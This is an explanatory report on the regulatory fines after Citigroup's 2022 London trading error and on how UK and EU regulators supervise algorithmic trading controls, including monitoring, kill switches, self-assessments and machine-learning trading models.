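The FCA fined Citigroup's London company, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, £27,766,200, and the PRA fined it £33,880,000. Both fines had been reduced by 30% because the company settled. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

To calculate its fine, the FCA started with 15% of the revenue that the desks using PTE had earned since May 2013, when New York introduced its hard block. It therefore treated the London desk as exposed to this kind of error for nine years rather than 14 minutes. The PRA started with 25% of the European Delta One business's 2021 revenue. Each regulator then reduced its figure, partly because the other was also taking action.

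The combined fine of £61.6 million (about $78 million) exceeded the $48 million that Citigroup lost on the trades, whereas Knight's fine was less than 3% of its loss. Both UK regulators penalised Citigroup for its monitoring as well as for the missing limits. They could penalise the monitoring because they had the times of the alerts and the late e-mail, and could show that staff had received usable information and had not acted on it.

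BaFin, the German financial regulator, fined a German subsidiary, Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG, €12,975,000 for its lack of suitable limits and of controls against mistaken orders (BaFin, *Announcement Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The subsidiary had outsourced the monitoring and management of its algorithmic trading to the London company, but BaFin explained that the subsidiary remained responsible for designing its trading system appropriately (BaFin, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024).

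BaFin described the trader as working for the German company, while the FCA described the trader as working for the London company. Neither regulator explains the difference. Someone at a large bank may well work for more than one of its companies, but it should be clear which company has to supervise them.

Two exchanges imposed smaller penalties. Nasdaq Helsinki fined the German subsidiary €350,000, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. The Swiss exchange's sanctions commission imposed a fine of 500,000 Swiss francs for inadequate limits and risk controls. SIX Exchange Regulation published that decision without naming the firm.

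Citigroup told Banking Dive that the case arose from "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". This is accurate but omits that the person who made the error also found it, and that the market had already fallen by then.

Citigroup tightened its limits within two weeks. On 5 May 2022 it cut the hard block on each order in PTE from $2 billion to $250 million, and at about the same time it returned the price control in CitiSmart to 5%. On 13 May it added a $4 billion hard block on the value of a basket and extended the block at 95% of average daily volume to orders sent through the algorithms.

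The new basket limit would easily have stopped the $444 billion order. But the limit is almost 70 times the size of the basket the trader intended, and nearly three times the amount Citigroup sold that morning. A mistaken basket worth $3 billion could still get through, so the other limits still matter. The FCA's list of these early changes does not include a new pop-up or more monitoring staff, though Citigroup later carried out a much larger programme of repairs.

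In July 2022 the PRA ordered an outside review of the accident and of Citigroup's controls on share trading. The reviewer found that the early changes had addressed the immediate weaknesses and that senior staff had become involved promptly. But Citigroup had tested its controls one system at a time. Its testers might override a soft block in PTE, for example, but they never followed the order into CitiSmart and on towards an exchange. When the PRA published its findings in 2024, Citigroup still had to fix some of the problems from its earlier audits, and planned to finish by the end of 2025.

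## How regulators check supervision before anything goes wrong

The UK regulators investigating Citigroup's accident knew which morning, desk and order to examine. A regulator checking supervision before anything goes wrong has no specific event to investigate and far too few staff to watch every day of trading, so it starts from what firms write about themselves and looks more closely at a few of them.

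### The yearly self-assessment

Article 9 of RTS 6 requires a firm to assess its algorithmic trading every year and issue a validation report. The assessment must cover the firm's trading systems, algorithms and strategies, how it approves them and who is accountable, its plans for disruptions, and its overall compliance with Article 17 of MiFID II. The European Commission intended the assessment to give a firm a full understanding of its trading software, including software that another company wrote.

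The firm's risk management function writes the report with help from people who know the technology, and tells the compliance staff about any deficiencies. If the firm has internal auditors, they then audit the report, and senior management must approve it. The firm must correct the deficiencies, but Article 9 sets no deadline. Nobody has to sign a personal certificate, whereas the chief executive of a US broker must sign one.

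Article 9 does not require the firm to send the report to its regulator, so the regulator has to ask for it. In the UK, a firm has 14 days to describe its trading strategies if the regulator asks, according to the FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018).

ESMA wants firms to state in the report whether they consider themselves compliant with each relevant article of RTS 6, and to clearly explain their overall conclusion. This makes gaps easy to spot, whereas a firm could leave an awkward subject out of a general essay without anyone noticing. ESMA also expects national regulators to check that the right people wrote, audited and approved the report.

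A firm could follow this format and still reveal very little. Under Article 16, for example, it might write "Compliant: risk staff monitor all trading in real time". The entry would be far more useful if it gave the number of people on each shift, the number of alerts in the busiest hour and the slowest response of the year, but ESMA does not ask for these figures.

The yearly stress tests have a similar limitation. Under Article 10, a firm must test whether its controls, including its kill functionality and real-time monitoring, can withstand heavier order flow or market stress. The firm must run the tests at twice its recent peak of messages and trades, which mainly puts a load on computers. If twice as many messages produced twice as many alerts, the monitoring staff would have half as long for each one. A firm could check whether they would cope by showing them the alerts from the stress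 test, but Article 10 does not expressly require this.

### What compliance staff have to know

Article 2 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who understand them in detail. Compliance staff must always be able to reach the people responsible for each algorithm, and must always be able either to use the kill functionality themselves or to reach somebody who can. A firm that outsources compliance must give the outside company the same information it would give its own staff.

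"General understanding" is vague, but it presumably means that a compliance officer should know what an algorithm is for, where it trades and what would count as misbehaviour, without needing to read its code. An inspector could test this by picking an algorithm from the firm's list and asking the officer what it would do if prices suddenly fell by 5%. The duty to stay in contact is even easier to test, because the inspector can ask the officer to telephone whoever controls the kill switch and time how long it takes to get an answer.

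### What the PRA adds for banks

The PRA (2018) set out more detailed expectations in supervisory statement SS5/18, which has applied since 30 June 2018. It had reviewed firms' algorithmic trading between November 2014 and March 2017, according to Corporate Law and Governance (2018). The statement applies directly to banks and other firms that the PRA regulates. Most firms that trade only with their own money answer to the FCA alone, so the statement does not cover them, as the National Law Review's *PRA Publishes Policy and Supervisory Statements on Algorithmic Trading* explains.

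Under the statement, a bank's management must identify the senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading and include this in the manager's formal statement of responsibilities. Each algorithm and each risk control needs a named owner. Risk staff should have the authority to question and restrict algorithmic trading.

The PRA also expects firms to keep one inventory of algorithms and another of risk controls. For each control, the second should list the current setting, who may change it, how far they may change it without permission, and who receives its alerts. Staff who did not develop the algorithms should review both inventories at least once a year. Such a review ought to catch a limit that somebody loosened in an emergency and forgot to tighten. Citigroup's threshold was such a limit, and it was still at 15% in May 2022, almost four years after SS5/18 began to apply to the firm's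 London company.

In its draft, the PRA expected the inventories to be "immediately available" to everyone who oversees the trading. It dropped "immediately" from the final version, according to Mondaq's *UK Prudential Regulator Confirms Algorithmic Trading Expectations* (2018). The change would matter during a 14-minute accident, when staff could not wait an hour for a document, but it makes no difference to a yearly review.

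Some of the expectations would have exposed weaknesses at Knight. A bank should measure delays in its risk systems as well as its trading systems. Knight's position monitor ran late when volume was high. Risk staff should work out what would happen if an algorithm or its controls malfunctioned and trading continued unchecked. The bank should also review every incident in which an algorithm or a control does not work as intended, even if the bank loses no money.

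SS5/18 is more demanding than RTS 6 on kill switches. The switch must have an owner and a written procedure that covers what happens to outstanding orders, what to consider before stopping trading, and who may restart it. The bank must periodically test the switch, including how fast it works.

The result of a shutdown test depends on when timing starts. A bank that times only how long orders take to cancel after somebody presses the button will probably record a very short time. If Tyler Capital had timed its 2017 shutdown that way, it would have missed most of the half hour its staff took to diagnose the problem and decide to stop. Because the PRA's procedure includes the decision to stop, a fair test should start with the first alert.

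### The FCA's reviews of 2018 and 2025

The FCA has published two reviews of algorithmic trading across several firms. For the first, published in February 2018, it examined how firms developed, tested and introduced their algorithms. It interviewed traders, researchers and software developers, and met risk staff, compliance staff and senior managers.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents. It assessed whether the firm had addressed every part of RTS 6, how good the self-assessment was, and what evidence supported its conclusions. It then sent a data request and looked further into specific areas, partly through meetings with the firms.

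| Subject | 2018 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories of algorithms | Some firms could offer only generic descriptions | Most were complete, but some did not name the people approved to operate an algorithm |
| Compliance staff | Many at smaller specialist firms were closely involved but did not always have the skills to challenge traders; those at larger firms were not always fully involved | Some had very strong technical knowledge; others knew too little to challenge trading effectively |
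| Material changes to algorithms | Firms had difficulty showing what counted as one | Most firms had a clear and consistent definition |
| Pre-trade controls | All firms had the main types, with large differences in sophistication | All firms had adequate controls, but it was not always clear who owned them |
| Kill functionality | A reminder of the duty, with no findings on speed | No published findings |

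The FCA concluded that self-assessments had improved since 2018. It isn't clear which documents it compared, because the 2018 findings came from reviews carried out before MiFID II took effect. Some of the apparent improvement may also come from the choice of firms. The ten firms in 2025 specialised in algorithmic trading, while the earlier work included banks and investment managers, some of which did not.

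Even in 2025, some self-assessments omitted whole subjects, such as outsourced technology and the training of compliance staff. Others relied on out-of-date policies, and some firms were too slow to fix problems they had found themselves. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms lacked a good technical understanding of how those algorithms had been developed. A decade earlier, Coombs had heard about German banks with a similar problem.

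The missing names matter because monitoring staff who see a strange order need to know whom to call. UK firms must certify that the staff who approve, change or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job, and in March 2026 the FCA had 1,575 people registered as algorithmic traders, according to its *Information on algorithmic traders* (2026). But the register does not link these people to particular algorithms, as a firm's inventory is meant to do.

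The FCA found that some firms had few staff to handle a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse. Analysts investigate these alerts after the trading, so the finding does not show that real-time monitoring desks were short of people. The FCA also described it as good practice to have a second person re-examine a random sample of closed alerts, as some firms did. This would suit real-time alerts too, and it tests judgement as well as speed because the second person can disagree with the first.

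The FCA wrote "some", "many" and "most" instead of giving exact numbers, which would have been easy with only ten firms. Perhaps it wanted to avoid identifying anyone, but readers cannot tell whether a weakness affected two firms or five.

The FCA gave every firm individual feedback. According to *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, it also asked two firms for attestations, which are formal statements that a firm has done, or will do, what the regulator wants. The FCA released its original data request with the reply and said it had made no more such requests since completing the review. It replied in September 2025, only weeks after the findings came out, so we can infer little from this about its later supervision.

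The published findings of the FCA's review of ten firms do not cover kill functionality or how long staff took to respond to real-time alerts. The FCA may have examined both and given the firms its findings privately, but outsiders cannot learn from the review how quickly any of the ten could stop trading or whether they had practised doing so. Most of the ten are the kind of firm that SS5/18 does not cover, so the PRA's expectation of a timed test would not apply to them. The fastest trading firms may therefore face less pressure than banks to measure how quickly their staff can halt trading.

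### The EU-wide review of pre-trade controls

After the Citigroup accident, ESMA and national regulators sent questionnaires to a sample of firms. In January 2024 they followed up with a more detailed exercise that ran through the year. ESMA (2024) said the exercise would cover how firms chose their limits and used hard and soft blocks, how the controls fitted with credit and risk limits, who monitored the controls, and what happened when firms outsourced trading to countries outside the EU.

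Some summaries give the wrong date for this review. Global Relay, for instance, places it in 2022, which was the year of the crash.

ESMA announced in July 2025 that firms' practices for pre-trade controls varied and were not always robust, according to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025). It did not give the number of firms or say which controls were weak. ESMA gave detailed guidance in the February 2026 briefing, almost four years after the crash.

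The exercise was slow, but it let regulators compare many firms. A limit that seems reasonable when a regulator inspects one firm may turn out to be ten times as high as the limits competitors set for similar trading. The briefing's advice on parent orders, overrides and the independence of monitoring staff suggests that the regulators found disagreements about what the rules required.

### Inspections, outside experts and data feeds

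ESMA suggests that national regulators turn its briefing into checklists and training for their own staff. Unlike someone reading reports, inspectors on site can ask to see the screen that monitoring staff use, count the alerts waiting, and find out whether the person covering for an absent colleague knows what to do. However, a visit lasts only days, and staff tend to be most attentive when a regulator is in the room.

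UK regulators can also order a review by a "skilled person", an outside expert who reports on a firm's systems, as the PRA did with Citigroup in July 2022. They can do this before an accident happens. *Information on S166 notices for RTS 22 transaction reporting or market surveillance* (2025) gives yearly counts since 2021 of the reviews the FCA commissioned into potential failings in transaction reporting and market surveillance. An outside expert can spend months following orders from one system to the next, and the reviewer at Citigroup found that the bank had never tested its controls that way.

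In the US, FINRA's examiners benefit from returning to the same brokers over the years, but the faults FINRA publishes mostly concern limits and paperwork.

*FCA tests automated data feeds as part of shift to AI-driven supervision* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the FCA is testing data feeds that run directly from firms to the regulator. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that in October 2026 the FCA announced plans to become an "agentic regulator" that uses AI to analyse firms' activities and intervene sooner. A feed of alerts and responses could show a regulator that a firm had left alerts unopened for an hour, without waiting for the next self-assessment. However, neither announcement specifies such a feed, and someone at the regulator would also have to read the alerts.

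### Trading systems that use machine learning

All these checks depend on the firm being able to describe what its algorithm does. This is harder with machine learning, in which software adjusts its own calculations to fit data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

The EU's AI Act adds little for trading algorithms. It bans some AI systems, sets strict duties for those it classes as high-risk, requires disclosure that certain others are AI, and leaves the rest unregulated. Trading algorithms are not currently on the high-risk list, though ESMA notes that the list is reviewed yearly. Disclosure duties may apply to systems that interact directly with people, such as a program that chats with clients about their orders. For most trading software, RTS 6 therefore remains the main source of rules, and it does not mention AI.

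ESMA applies two existing duties to AI. It says regulators should check how a firm has dealt with AI in its yearly self-assessment. It also concludes that, because Article 2 requires compliance staff to understand the algorithms, algorithms should be explainable and firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions.

ESMA does not define what counts as a sufficient explanation. A firm may be able to explain which data its model uses, what it predicts and how it behaved in past crises, but not why it sold a particular share at 10:42. Requiring an explanation for each trade could rule out many neural networks, which combine very large numbers of learned values. A general explanation of the model is probably enough for most supervision, since controls such as a hard block can stop a €200 million order whether or not anyone understands the reason for it.

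Monitoring staff do need some explanation of how a model works, however. Article 16 requires alerts that help them identify "unanticipated" trading, and they can only do this if they know what to anticipate. Suppose a model suddenly starts selling bank shares. If staff know that it reacts to interest rates, and rates have just moved, they can judge whether the sales make sense. Without that knowledge, they can only stop the model whenever it does something unexpected or learn to ignore unexpected trades.

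#### Retraining and small changes

RTS 6 requires a firm to retest an algorithm after a substantial update. But many models change gradually as firms retrain them on recent data. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

Suppose a firm retrains a model every night and runs a full test only if the model's average order has grown by more than 5% since the night before. If each retraining increases the average order by 1%, the firm never runs a full test, even though the average order doubles in 70 nights. If the firm instead compared each version with the last one that passed a full test, the fifth retraining would trigger a new test, because the total increase would then be just over 5%.

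The PRA's SS5/18 warns firms against deliberately splitting a significant change into smaller ones that face easier tests. Retraining can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

ESMA says it would be good practice to consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining. But if a firm treated every nightly retraining as a substantial update, a designated person would have to authorise about 250 updates a year. That person might soon approve them as automatically as Citigroup's trader dismissed warnings. It would probably be better to run the routine comparisons by computer and require a person's approval only for versions that differ noticeably from the last tested one.

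Frequent retraining also weakens the yearly self-assessment. By the time senior management approves the validation report, it may describe a model that the firm has since replaced many times. The report would stay useful longer if it assessed the retraining process and the limits around the model as well as the model's current behaviour.

#### Signals from AI

At some firms, a machine learning model only produces a signal, such as a prediction that a share will fall, and a conventional algorithm turns that signal into orders. A firm might argue that only the conventional algorithm needs close supervision because it places the orders.

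The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reports that some firms generate trading signals with neural networks, generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that conventional software often acts on these signals without human intervention. ESMA wants firms to consider the full range of possible signals when they set their pre-trade controls. This is sensible because the conventional software may correctly carry out a bad instruction. If a firm has tested it only with signals to trade up to 10,000 shares, the firm has learned little about what will happen when a retrained model produces a signal for 200,000.

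#### What regulators have found so far

There is little published evidence on how well trading firms supervise these systems. In 2018 the FCA wrote that consistent development and testing were particularly important for firms using machine learning. In its published 2025 findings, it told firms to keep testing up to date with technological advances but reported nothing specific about machine learning. ESMA's briefing describes the use of AI signals but does not report how many firms use them or how often they go wrong.

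In October 2026, Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that the FCA had detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies. That figure covers the whole financial industry, so it does not show whether trading firms do better or worse than others.

### Checking documents and checking people

Most of these checks arguably test a firm's documents more than its people. The FCA's 2025 review started with self-assessments, and a firm could do well at that stage by writing them skillfully, even if nobody read its alerts. Knight's staff reviewed its controls before the accident and concluded that the firm complied. Citigroup's auditors judged one desk's alert monitoring to be effective 18 months before that desk failed to escalate hundreds of alerts.

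The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, sent a questionnaire to 239 investment firms in autumn 2025 and found that many had well-organised policies but did not carry them out well enough (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The survey was not limited to algorithmic traders. It also relied on firms' own answers, and firms are likely to rate themselves favourably, so the weakness in execution could be worse than they reported.

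Regulators can argue that they have to inspect what exists before an accident, such as limits, inventories and staffing plans, because they cannot yet examine how staff responded to one. These safeguards also matter most when software acts faster than people can react. An inspector who compared Citigroup's controls in New York and London before May 2022 could have noticed that London had no hard block on the value of a basket, without having to judge whether anyone there was attentive.

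This reply is convincing about limits but less so about monitoring, because Citigroup's monitoring arrangements could have passed a checklist inspection. Such an inspection would not have shown how the people on the desk responded to alerts. Some evidence of this exists before any accident, because staff deal with false alarms, rejected orders and small malfunctions all the time. A regulator could choose twenty of these from the past year and ask the firm to show who noticed each one, when, and what they did about it. If the firm had kept no such records, the request would at least reveal that.

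Regulators can also learn from drills. Firms already have to test their continuity plans and emergency contacts, so a regulator can ask who took part, how long they took and what went wrong. But people usually perform better when they know a test is coming, and a firm may be tempted to put its best staff on duty. An unannounced drill on a public holiday, while one desk was covering for another, would more closely match the conditions of Citigroup's accident.
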